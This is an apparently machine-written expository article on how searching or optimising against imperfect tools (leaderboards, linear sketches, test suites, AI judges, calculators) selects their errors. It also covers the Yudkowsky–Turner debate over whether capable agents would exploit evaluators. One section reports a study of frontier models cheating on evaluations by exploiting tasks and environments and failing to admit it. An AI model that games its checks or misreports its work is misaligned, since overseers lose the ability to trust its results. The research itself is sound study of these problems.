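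Fresh data remains the simplest defence where it is practical to collect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses it for AI agents that propose changes to themselves. The agent must freeze each proposed change before anyone collects the sample used to test it, and the statistical guarantee does not cover repeated inspection of one fixed sample.

It also helps to know how many adaptive rounds an analysis contains. The leaderboard attack has two, because the entrant could send the first 1,000 submissions together and needs their scores only to prepare the last one. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) describes a method intended to find an upper limit on the number of rounds from an analyst's code before it runs, so that the analyst can estimate the possible error in advance.

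### Linear sketches

Leaderboard errors come from a limited sample. A linear sketch makes errors because it reduces a list of n numbers to r weighted totals, where r is usually much smaller than n. The designer chooses the weights at random and then keeps them fixed. The sketch usually estimates the list's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

One classic design, the AMS sketch, gives each entry in a list of numbers a random plus or minus sign and adds up the results. The square of this total equals the list's squared length on average. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a simple way to make the sketch fail, which is to start with a list of zeros, try adding 1 to each entry in turn, and keep each change that raises the estimate enough.

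With a single total and 10,000 entries, this procedure keeps nearly all the entries that share one sign, about 5,000 of them. The true squared length is then about 5,000, but the total is also about 5,000 in size, so the estimate, which is the square of the total, is about 25 million. Practical versions average several totals, which makes them accurate for any list fixed in advance. Woodruff and Zhou show that the procedure can still push the estimate to the order of n^(3/2) while the true squared length is at most n. The procedure keeps whatever raises the score, as the planner does when it adds features to its bracket.

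Hardt and Woodruff proved that every linear sketch has this weakness, even on the easy task of distinguishing lists of length at most 1 from lists of length at least B, for some B of 2 or more, with either answer acceptable in between. If the number of totals r is below n by at least a small logarithmic margin, an algorithm that sees only the answers can find, with high probability, a distribution of inputs on which the sketch is wrong a fixed share of the time. In effect, a linear sketch has to store almost the whole list to be safe. The algorithm needs at most r rounds and a number of queries polynomial in r and B. Neither unlimited computing power in reading the sketch nor randomness added to the answers prevents the failure.

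The proof starts from the fact that any linear sketch with fewer totals than entries (r < n) gives the same totals for some pairs of different lists. For example, a sketch that stored only the difference between two numbers would give zero for both (700, 700) and (0, 0), and no method of reading the total could tell them apart. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate such pairs, but Hardt and Woodruff's algorithm finds them from the answers alone.

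The algorithm first queries the sketch on many random lists. Each list has a component that affects the totals and one that does not, and the sketch's answer can depend only on the first. If the lists' typical length is suitable, those that the sketch classes as long have slightly more of the first component than average. The excess in one list is tiny, so the algorithm collects many such lists and calculates the direction in which they vary most. This direction lies almost entirely within what the sketch measures.

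The algorithm then removes that direction from its later queries and repeats the process. After at most r rounds, the remaining queries barely affect the totals. Long and short lists then produce almost the same totals, so the sketch must misclassify many of them. If the sketch makes enough mistakes before that point, the algorithm stops early. Making the sketch more accurate doesn't prevent this, because its correct answers reveal which directions it measures.

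The theorem is a limited guide to practice because the attack in its original proof is enormous: the number of queries at each step grows as the eleventh power of n. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* reduces the total to about k² log k queries for a sketch with k totals, at a fixed level of accuracy. Known defences withstand about k² queries, so the gap is only a factor of about log k. *Adaptively Robust Resettable Streaming* (2026) lists several popular sketches, including AMS, that can be broken with a number of queries that grows only in proportion to the sketch's size. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) extends impossibility results of this kind from real numbers to integers.

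The general attacks use queries designed to expose the sketch, so an ordinary optimiser might not find the sketch's errors as quickly. The theorem also does not rule out sketches with a weaker guarantee that covers every input at once. In Hardt and Woodruff's example, the task is to recover the largest entries of a list. If one of 10,000 entries is 100 and the others are all 1 or −1, a reconstruction of all zeros can satisfy the weaker guarantee.

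### Robust streaming and its costs

Sketches often summarise a stream of data, and their answers can affect what arrives next. Hardt and Woodruff mention a shop that uses a sketch to estimate its best-selling items and then changes its stock, which alters later sales. The obvious defence is to use a new, independent sketch for every answer. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) treats this as the baseline and counts a sketch as robust only if the number of queries it withstands grows faster than its size.

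*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2020) presents methods that use much less memory. One of them, sketch switching, runs several independent sketches and publishes an answer from one. It repeats that answer until the next sketch's estimate differs from it by a set factor, then publishes the new estimate and retires the sketch that produced it. An agent therefore learns about a sketch's random weights only after the system has stopped using it.

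The number of sketches needed depends on how often the answer can change. If data is only added to the stream, a length that grows from 1 to a billion can double at most 30 times, so about 30 sketches are enough for an answer within a factor of two. Another method in the framework uses a single sketch but makes its chance of failure so small that it is probably right for every sequence of answers it could give. Woodruff and Zhou report that this adds only a logarithmic factor to the memory.

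Deletions make the problem harder because the answer can rise and fall many times. Using differential privacy to hide the random weights reduces the number of copies to roughly its square root, but for long streams the memory can still be polynomial in the length of the list. Woodruff and Zhou also present an algorithm that estimates squared length under both insertions and deletions. At a fixed accuracy, its memory grows only as a power of log n, which linear sketches cannot achieve.

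### Tools with fixed errors

A calculator, a test suite or a simulator with fixed settings usually makes no random choices. The same is true of a linear sketch once its designer has chosen the weights. Attacks on the sketch succeed because its errors stay the same while the agent learns which inputs produce them.

Repeating a query to such a tool gives the same wrong answer, so averaging the answers does not help, but querying other, randomly chosen inputs can sometimes recover the right answer. Switching to another copy of the tool also fails, because every copy has the same fault. If an agent saves a falsely scored design, it or another agent can submit the design at any later time and get the same score with one query. When agents share their best designs, the search pressure on the tool comes from their combined queries.

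Adding noise to the answers protects a leaderboard because the attacker has to combine many slight differences in score. It would not protect the bracket planner from a false score of 5,000, which would still stand out.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, examined how much a tool loses by being deterministic. They considered tools that answer questions about a population from a sample of n records. Randomised methods can handle about n² adaptive queries, but for any deterministic method, some agent can force a serious error within about n log n queries. The agent works out how the tool would answer for every possible sample and chooses questions whose answers each rule out a large share of those samples. Once it has identified the sample, it asks about a pattern that exists in the sample but not in the population.

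This requires unlimited computing power. Against an agent with realistic limits, a deterministic method can also handle about n² queries by using some of its data to generate noise that looks random, if secure pseudorandom generators exist.

These results do not imply that an adaptive search will find an isolated fault quickly. If a calculator is wrong on exactly one of M inputs, each equally likely to be the faulty one, a correct answer rules out only the input tried. The agent therefore needs (M + 1)/2 queries on average to find the fault, however it uses the earlier answers. Many real faults fall between this case and the bracket with 20 useless features, because one cause often affects many related inputs, as the five missing table entries did in the Pentium. An agent that has found one error of this kind can find others by searching nearby.

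## The argument over whether a sensible agent would search for tool errors

The formulas and theorems so far assume an agent that compares many candidates, or moves step by step to better ones, and keeps whatever scores best. AI safety researchers disagree about whether an intelligent agent would plan this way once it knows that its tools make mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that strongly optimizing an imperfect estimate finds the errors in that estimate, whatever the agent wants. He calls this Goodhart's curse, because it combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. Alex Turner replies that only certain ways of planning cause the extreme form of the problem, and that a sensible agent has good reason to avoid them.

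Both are mainly concerned with how to give an AI system the right goals. Their arguments also apply to calculators and simulators, with one difference that favors Turner. An engineer whose software rates a weak bridge as safe has failed by her own standards, so she has a reason to prevent such errors, whereas a system with mistaken goals has no reason to avoid a result that satisfies them.

### The case for concern

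Applied to a tool, Yudkowsky's argument has five premises:

1. The tool estimates something the agent cares about, and for some candidates the estimate is too high.
2. The agent searches a large set of candidates and acts on the one with the highest estimate, or close to it.
3. Upward errors are more common among the highest estimates than among candidates in general.
4. At least one candidate within reach of the search has an upward error large enough to beat the candidates that are really good.
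5. A more capable agent searches more widely, so it reaches rarer and larger errors.

If all five hold, a capable agent will tend to act on a tool error, even though the tool is almost always right and the agent isn't trying to find errors. Yudkowsky describes the optimization as neutral, meaning that the agent looks only for high estimates.

An answer in the LessWrong forum discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* illustrates this with a tabletop role-playing game. (A property is adversarially robust if it holds even for inputs selected to break it.) The organiser has invented the rules and plans long tactical battles, but the players discover that the rules let them combine bread, garlic and a basic healing potion into an explosive that kills every enemy. They have nothing against the organiser and were only looking for strong moves,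 the strongest of which relied on an oversight in the rules.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent can collect upward errors even if it never lists its options. Some software improves a design in small steps, each in the direction that raises the estimate fastest. It reaches a design with a high estimate without comparing ten million finished designs, and he argues that it still collects upward errors on the way. He also argues that if the agent adds a rule for rejecting suspicious candidates, the search favours bad candidates that the rule fails to reject.

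Some of the premises are better supported than others. The optimizer's curse supports the claim that overestimated options are concentrated at the top of the ranking. It does not show that any error is large enough to make the top-ranked option a bad choice, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for this. Theorems by Kwa and colleagues on light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors have since supplied some of those conditions.

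### An agent that cares about the outcome

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. While the boy is young, he finishes his homework either way. But as he grows cleverer, a boy who wants the high rating will study his mental model of his mother and eventually find that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at a particular angle, makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A boy who wants to work hard may be just as clever, but he has no reason to look for those symbols, because drawing them gets no work done.

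Turner accepts that scoring plans can be sensible, as when someone thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. Turner objects to an agent planning in order to get a high score, or considering every possible plan and taking the one that scores highest. Either approach needs a scorer that is right about even the most misleading plan possible. Turner is about 95 percent confident that people will not manage to train an automatic scorer that can withstand a planner of comparable intelligence.

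An agent that can think about its own methods can decide how to plan. Before she starts, the engineer can ask what would happen if she ran ten million designs through her software and built the one it rated highest. She knows that the software has faults and that such a search would probably find one, so she expects a bad bridge and chooses another method. Turner expects intelligent agents with very different goals to reason this way, since being fooled by one's own evaluations interferes with almost any goal. The wide search would also waste effort, because she would have to protect the software against her own search.

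In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter cfoster0 defends much the same position, arguing that people build on planning methods that have served them well and avoid methods they expect to mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible. Another participant imagines a genie that offers a book optimized to convince the reader that it solves a hard research problem. A reader who knows this should doubt that the book contains the solution, however convincing it seems.

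Turner accepts that such an agent can still make serious mistakes. In one counterexample, the hard-working boy reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agrees that the boy has acted on an upward error, but argues that he didn't go looking for it.

### What the agent would have to know

Blind selection can pick out a tool's errors even when the agent isn't looking for them. The boy's belief in amateur surgery was selected because it promised more hard work, and he had no idea it was wrong. The formula for rare errors includes the tool's rate of false scores and the number of candidates, but not what the agent wants. Two engineers who run the same designs through the same software and build the top-scoring one will build the same bridge, even if one cares about safety and the other only about the rating.

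Good motives can reduce the risk only by changing what the agent does. It might generate different candidates, compare fewer of them or check the winner by other means. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a related distinction between a main AI system's ability to exploit a helper system and its incentive to do so. The paper considers both when it rates how likely such exploitation is under various approaches to alignment. The ratings rest on the authors' judgment, and they show at least some risk in every approach.

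In the LessWrong thread, cfoster0 and a commenter called DaemonicSigil discuss at length how much the agent must know to change its search. DaemonicSigil describes a system with one network that proposes actions, another that predicts their consequences and a third that estimates how good those consequences are. The system explores many sequences of actions and takes the one with the best estimate. On this account, the first two networks together amount to a search for inputs that the third overrates.

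DaemonicSigil gives the example of an AI system that wants diamonds but whose evaluation also counts "Liemonds", fakes that are far cheaper to produce. cfoster0 sees no reason why the system would make them. It learned its habits by obtaining real diamonds, and those habits lead it to study geology or visit jewellers. Fakes come from a different process, so it would not make them by accident while trying to make diamonds. It would have to set out to maximize its own evaluation, which cfoster0 regards as a different goal from getting diamonds. DaemonicSigil answers that an agent at least as intelligent as a human has original ideas, and would sooner or later think of one that promises many times the usual score.

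Whether a sensible agent would run into a tool's errors depends on whether its ordinary expertise suggests ideas that the tool misjudges. Software that fails only on bridges no engineer would draw is fairly safe for someone who starts from established designs. But if the software overrates very slender decks, a good engineer may run into the error through honest work, because slender decks save material and she has good reason to try them.

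A third commenter, tailcalled, points out that relying on methods that worked before requires a robust way to measure whether they worked. An engineer who judges her earlier designs by the software's ratings will count the designs it overrated as successes. Inspections of finished bridges would give her a better record, but she would learn little from them about types of bridge that nobody has built.

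Any agent with limited time has to leave most possible plans out of its search, and cfoster0 treats this as an ordinary part of searching well. DaemonicSigil doubts that the plans an agent drops to save time will happen to be the misleading ones. Leaving out the misleading plans on purpose requires knowing which they are, and knowing that would already solve much of the problem.

For tools, this objection is too strong in one respect. An engineer who knows where her software fails can exclude the designs it misjudges. If she knows only roughly how often it fails, she can't identify those designs, but she can still limit how many designs she compares.

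### Ten bridge designs or ten million

Suppose the engineer's software gives one design in a million a false score higher than any correct score, and scores the rest exactly. The designs' true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the fault is equally likely to affect good and bad designs. The last column of the table shows what she would gain from the search if the software had no fault.

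| Designs compared | Chance that the winner is a tool error | Average quality of the best design, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 4.9 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 5.3 |

When the engineer searches ten million designs, all five premises of the case for concern hold, and she almost certainly builds a bridge no better than a random design, however much she cares about the people who will cross it. With only ten designs, she still picks the design with the highest score, but the search is too small to make the fault a serious risk.

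Turner can accept every figure in the table, but he denies that a sensible engineer would act on the winner of the largest search, and that becoming more intelligent must mean searching that way. In the LessWrong thread, cfoster0 likewise concedes that an agent that scores every possible plan and chooses by the scores would need a scorer that withstands adversarial inputs. The other side denies that an agent can restrict its search enough to be safe while keeping most of the benefit. DaemonicSigil says that weakening the search far enough can make a system as safe as anyone likes, but also stops it from achieving much.

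According to the table, if the engineer compares only ten designs with this tool, she gives up about 70 percent of the improvement she would get by comparing ten million with an exact tool. She can also choose a search of intermediate size. Comparing 10,000 designs gives up only about a quarter of that improvement, at a risk of 1 percent, or about 10 percent if false scores are really ten times as common as she thinks. Either risk is far too high for a bridge, so she would also need an independent check on the winning design.

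Competition may push the engineer towards the larger search, the worry being that a planner that takes the maximum over everything will beat one that holds back. Turner disagrees because he thinks the first planner spends its resources finding ways to fool itself. He is right about the software in the table, since a rival who uses it to compare ten million designs ends up with a worse bridge. But if only one design in a trillion had a false score, the rival's risk of choosing such a design would be 0.001 percent, and the engineer who stopped at 10,000 would lose to a better design. If the client judges the bridges by their ratings alone, the rival wins in both cases, though in the first case building the bridge could reveal the error.

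How the engineer got her ten designs matters as much as their number. Suppose a design program generated ten million candidates, scored them with the same software and gave her the top ten. On average, the software gives ten of the ten million designs a false score, so about nine of the ten on her list are tool errors. Choosing among only ten, as Turner recommends, then gives her almost no protection against those errors. The question of how the options were selected also applies to people who consider only two or three plans, since something in their thinking selected those plans from all the others.

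A generator that never learned from the tool's scores gives better protection. cfoster0 gives the example of drawing 10,000 pictures from a generator of natural-looking images and keeping the five that a face-recognition program rates most face-like. The recogniser would give higher scores to certain meaningless patterns, but cfoster0 bets that all five pictures would show faces, because the generator hardly ever produces such patterns. Nobody in the thread ran this test.

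DaemonicSigil agrees that the method could be safe up to a point and measures that point in bits of selection, where each halving of the set of candidates counts as one bit. If the generator produces a misleading candidate only once in 2^n draws, the agent can safely apply a little less than n bits. The engineer's software gives a false score to one design in a million, so n is about 20. Picking one design from ten takes 3.3 bits, picking one from 10,000 takes 13, and picking one from ten million takes 23. Using the same software to cut ten million designs to a shortlist of ten takes about 20 bits, so the engineer reaches the limit before she sees the list.

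Selection also accumulates over a series of small choices. The bracket planner that added 20 useless features one at a time never compared more than two designs at once, but its choices amounted to 20 bits of selection in total. Turner's own rough sketch of a sensible planner generates five changes to its current plan, adopts the first that raises the predicted result, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. If the prediction comes from a tool with many small upward errors, this planner will also adopt changes that only look better because of those errors. The sketch leaves a lot out, including much of the reflection that Turner relies on, but the agent would have to track its total selection over the whole process and not just the number of plans it compares at once.

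Yudkowsky leaves some room for agreement, since he lists mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching as hard as possible, among the possible remedies. One such proposal is quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the candidates (see "Discounting winners, searching less and adding a second tool"). But he worries that a flawed definition of "mild" could leave a loophole for strong optimization.

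### Evidence about motive

Turner's distinction matters most when an agent knowingly exploits an error. If two agents both recognize a bug in a test, the one that wants a passing result will use the bug, while the one that wants a working program has no reason to. If what an agent wants depends on its training and not on its intelligence, more capable AI systems should be no more inclined to cheat than weaker ones.

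*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A model cheats when it exploits a task or its environment instead of solving the task. According to CyberScoop, a model's tendency to cheat was not related to its capability, and the researchers think the tendency comes from training and alignment techniques. This supports Turner's view that intelligence alone does not make an agent exploit its evaluator.

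None of these findings concerns blind selection. An agent that scores ten million bridge designs with faulty software and submits the winner, as instructed, breaks no rule and would count as honest in a cheating test, but it almost certainly submits a tool error. A model that often cheats would run the same risk as one that never does if both searched in the same way, so training that removed cheating altogether would not change the figures in the table.

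Cheating is also an imprecise measure of whether agents knowingly exploit tool errors. The cheating CyberScoop describes includes searching the internet for solutions and attacking unrelated systems, neither of which requires a tool to give a wrong answer. Models also failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and when a user challenged them, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong. Some may have thought the shortcut was legitimate, in which case they were not knowingly exploiting an error.

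Even when a search selects a tool's error blindly, the agent's motive can affect what happens afterward. If the winning bridge design has a score of 5,000 on a scale that stops at 100, an agent that looks at the result will probably realize that something is wrong. An agent that wants a sound bridge would then discard the design or report the fault, while one that wants a high score would submit it. But this safeguard works only when the error is noticeable, and a false score of 99 would give even a conscientious agent no reason to check it.

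## Controlled experiments with imperfect tests and faulty calculators

Researchers have measured the two stages of this problem separately. In some experiments, they have a language model produce many candidates, then count the wrong ones that a test accepts. In others, they give a model a false result from a calculator and record whether it notices.

### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

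Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on fixed inputs and compare its output with the right answer. They treated these tests as the tool and much larger test sets for the same tasks as the truth, so a program that passed the first and failed the second was an upward tool error. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task. One weak model, Command Light, wrote 1,000 per HumanEval task because it so often produced no program that passed.

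Models that solved tasks less often at the first attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those the tests accepted. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, this share was so large that they could not have matched the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment, however many programs they wrote. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. More than a tenth of accepted programs were wrong on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis.

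The researchers read ten of the wrong programs. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and the program returned them but cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty input or ran too slowly on a long one. This is a simple case of blind selection, because the model wrote each program without seeing any test results and the search kept whichever program failed only on inputs the tests did not cover.

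The larger test sets had faults too. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, mainly because the checking code could not handle very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues removed those tasks, but they could not remove wrong programs that passed both sets, so the measured error rates are probably too low. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) shows that a wrong program can pass a benchmark's full test suite. It describes a system that searches for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, and one of those inputs exposed such a program.

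### The best number of attempts

To find out when a model should stop trying, Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct submission as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, then compared every limit up to 200 attempts. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

A simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B shows why the limit is so low. About 58 percent of the HumanEval tasks were easy for Llama, and 87 percent of its programs for those tasks were correct. For the other 42 percent of tasks, only 13 percent of its programs were correct. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, 100 tasks would turn out as follows.

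| Most attempts per task | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Net benefit if an error costs 1 | Net benefit if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 44.9 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 47.2 | 30.1 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 46.1 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 44.5 | 19.2 |
| No limit | 71.6 | 28.4 | 43.2 | 14.9 |

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct program, the model should stop after two attempts. If the penalty is twice the reward, one attempt is best, and if it is more than about five times the reward, the model should not try. The precision ceiling is 96 percent on the easy tasks and 37 percent on the hard ones. Almost every attempt after the second goes to a hard task.

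The result varies between models for reasons nobody has explained. The share of false acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore make many more attempts when the penalty for an error was small. People wrote all the tests, so the experiment did not cover tests that a language model writes for itself. Those might reject correct programs as well as accept incorrect ones.

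### Which models produce more false positives

Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval and MBPP programs and got what looks like the opposite result. The tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by this rate almost matched the ranking by ability (rank correlation 0.97).

The two papers divide by different totals. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which is the false positive rate as defined here. Suppose a strong model writes 90 correct programs in 100 and a weak one writes 10. At Iyengar's two false positive rates, the tests accept about 3.1 wrong programs from the strong model and 1.4 from the weak one. Wrong programs then make up 3 percent of the strong model's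 accepted work and 12 percent of the weak model's, so the two findings are compatible.

A likely explanation for Iyengar's result is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, while a strong model's fail only in unusual cases that a short test suite omits. This makes the tests more likely to accept a wrong program from a strong model when it cannot solve the task. If the same rates applied to a task that neither model could solve, the strong model would have a 98 percent chance of getting at least one wrong program accepted in ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for the weak model.

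When the tool gives a score, part of the effect disappears if the passing mark is set separately for each model. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. When both Llama models had the same passing mark, the larger one's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set the mark for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers now passed more often in only 9 of the 19 cases, which is what chance would produce. The earlier difference arose because the larger model's answers, both right and wrong, scored higher. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no mark to adjust, so its error rate has to be measured again whenever a new model supplies the candidates.

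### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Iyengar also used a public collection of 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For 98 percent of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, scored about 43 percent however many answers it counted. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems, so a correct answer to one of these was usually among the 10,000 but far from the most common. A tool that identified correct answers perfectly could have scored 98 percent, 55 percentage points more than majority voting.

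Many systems ask other language models to judge the answers. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight such judges on MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 93.1 percent of the correct answers and 50.7 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. The judges also tended to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, about 15 percent would have been accepted by that many.

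Shared mistakes limit what more judging can achieve. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53.4 percent and of correct answers to 95.5 percent. The final success rate changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same step cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average precision ceiling from 57 to 64 percent. With 64 candidates, it added 4.8 points to the success rate. Which of these results an agent will get depends on whether a wrong answer that fools one judge tends to fool the others, not on the number of judges. A small set of answers already known to be right or wrong is enough to find out.

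Judges also reject correct candidates. On a set of real software issues, submitting a single attempt without any check fixed 32.5 percent of them. When the agent submitted that attempt only if an AI judge gave it at least an even chance of being correct, the rate fell to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some good repairs and there was no second attempt. Rejecting a correct candidate does little harm in a large search, but in a small one the harm can outweigh the benefit of the check.

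### How many answers it takes to trust a measured curve

All these results rest on curves that plot accuracy against the number of candidates. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) worked out how much data such a curve needs. For 100 questions and up to 64 candidates each, 6,400 answers give an unbiased estimate of every point. But picking the best number of candidates from the curve means choosing the highest of 64 noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to the experiment itself. A standard method needs 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that all 64 points are within about 3 percentage points of the truth. Their method, which compares repeated runs on the same question, needed 79,133.

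Their test used GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, on university-level science and mathematics questions, and scored each answer by the model's own confidence in it. As the number of candidate answers per question rose from 1 to 64, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 73.6 to 96.0 percent. The accuracy of the top-scoring answer rose only from 73.6 to 76.7 percent, and majority voting reached 78.7 percent.

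Selecting the top-scoring answer did little harm at this scale. Sarkar and Baichoo also examined 217 stored sets of scored answers, most of them scored by reward models and similar tools. No set's accuracy with 64 candidates was more than about 3 points below its best accuracy with fewer candidates. By 64, considering more candidates had mostly stopped helping, but it had not caused the collapse that the theory of heavy-tailed errors allows.

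That does not show what would happen in a much larger search with a much better tool. Suppose a wrong answer that outscores everything else turns up once in 680 draws. It lowers the accuracy of a single random answer by at most 0.15 points but can lower the accuracy of the best of 64 by 9 points. Any valid method must draw enough answers to rule out such a case, and Sarkar and Baichoo prove that the number required grows in proportion to the size of the search. For a search over a million candidates with the same margin of 3 points, their bound requires at least 18 million answers on average. Few of those answers would need an independent check, because only an answer that outscores every earlier one in its run can change the winner.

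The resampling experiments were far smaller than that. The bracket planner's calculator, wrong once in a million, would make one or two errors on average over all 1.28 million answers in Iyengar's mathematics data. Most stored sets in the other study held 100 answers per question, so the curves for larger searches come from reusing the same answers. Iyengar's results for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, suggest that averages can mislead here too. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but had much higher false positive rates on a few, so the good average gives little protection to an agent working on one of those few.

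The experiments also provide little evidence about adaptive search, because each model wrote its candidates independently, without learning how earlier ones had scored. A false positive rate measured this way does not predict how soon a program would reach an error if the model revised it after every test result. Sarkar and Baichoo extend their guarantees to answers that depend on earlier ones by treating each complete run as a single observation. The guarantees then cover only one fixed search method, so changing the method requires a new measurement.

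### Calculators that are silently wrong

Once a search has selected an error, the agent may still notice it before acting. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested this with a broken calculator. They generated 300 equations with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave each model the equation with a false result. The false result had one digit changed, digits added or removed, or the wrong sign. For example, a correct result of 25 might appear as 21, 205 or −25.

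The table shows how often five then-current models answered correctly despite the false result, with and without a warning that the tool could be wrong. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models only had to accept or reject a result. Half of those results were correct, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 50 percent.

| Model | Correct answers, no warning | Correct answers, with warning | Correct accept-or-reject decisions, no warning |
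|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 92% |
| Command-R | 16% | 14% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% |

The models were better at spotting a false result than at replacing it with the right one. They often copied the false number and made up a justification for it, and in the worst case a model did 47 points worse than it had with no tool. Whether they rejected a result depended more on how different its digits looked than on how far off it was. Rejections fell sharply when the correct answer was above a million, so people may not be able to rely on a model to catch a tool's errors in long calculations.

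Newer models still have this weakness. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 models write and run code to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and secretly altered every number the code printed. The smaller alterations multiplied or divided the number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and half also reversed its sign. With these alterations, the models gave the false number as their answer in 35.5 percent of cases on average. The rate was 33.5 percent on problems they had solved without the tool, so lack of ability was not the main reason. Individual models ranged from 4.9 percent for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. With larger alterations, by factors of about 2 to 101, the average was still 24.5 percent.

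Many of the models seemed to suspect a problem. They often ran more code when the results were false, and some wrote the correct value in their reasoning but gave the user the false one without a warning. These cases fall between blind selection and knowing exploitation, since the model had identified the error but had nothing to gain from using it. The same false numbers misled the models much less when they came from the user or from a passage of background text, so it seems to matter that the number came from a tool.

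Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar pattern in agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The agents recognized a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials when nothing was wrong, so the 58.8 percent overstates how well they can tell a false value from a true one. According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), an agent can do worse with a tool that keeps giving misleading results than with no results at all. Most of that evidence concerns information search, but a small trial with a calculator suggested the same.

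### Making agents check

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) compared ways of getting agents to check their tools. They gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and altered at most one tool result per problem. With correct tools, both models solved every graded problem. With one false result, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4 percent and Sonnet's to 81.5 percent. When the system made the models review their work before submitting it, both returned to 100 percent.

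An optional checking tool helped much less. Accuracy stayed between 79 and 85 percent, and the models rarely used the tool. In one version, they could request a review by a fresh copy of the model. They did so in 7 of 54 trials, and the answer was correct in all 7. They may have asked mainly when an error was already obvious, so this does not show that the reviewer would catch most errors if it ran on every trial.

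The perfect score for compulsory review is also a best case, because the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool and the fault went away after one result. In 11 of the 55 trials with compulsory review and a false result, the model repeated the query and received the correct answer. A calculator with a fixed flaw would have returned the same wrong number. Yang and colleagues, however, altered every result, and instructions to verify the tool's output still reduced the use of false numbers, with little loss of accuracy when the tool was working.

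In all the calculator experiments, the researchers decided where the errors would be, so they measured how an agent reacts to an error, not how often a search would lead it to one. Their tools were also wrong far more often than a good calculator is. An agent could have exposed the faulty code runner in Yang and colleagues' experiment by having it compute 2 + 2. The same check would almost never expose a calculator that fails on one input in a million.

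A rough calculation combines the two sets of experiments. The bracket planner that compares a million designs has a 63 percent chance of picking a winner with a false score. Suppose it then checks that winner as reliably as Kraishan's agents judged their tools, rejecting 58.8 percent of false scores and 26.8 percent of correct ones. About half of the winners it keeps would still have false scores. If it replaces each rejected winner with the next design on the list, it also becomes more likely to accept an error it cannot recognize.

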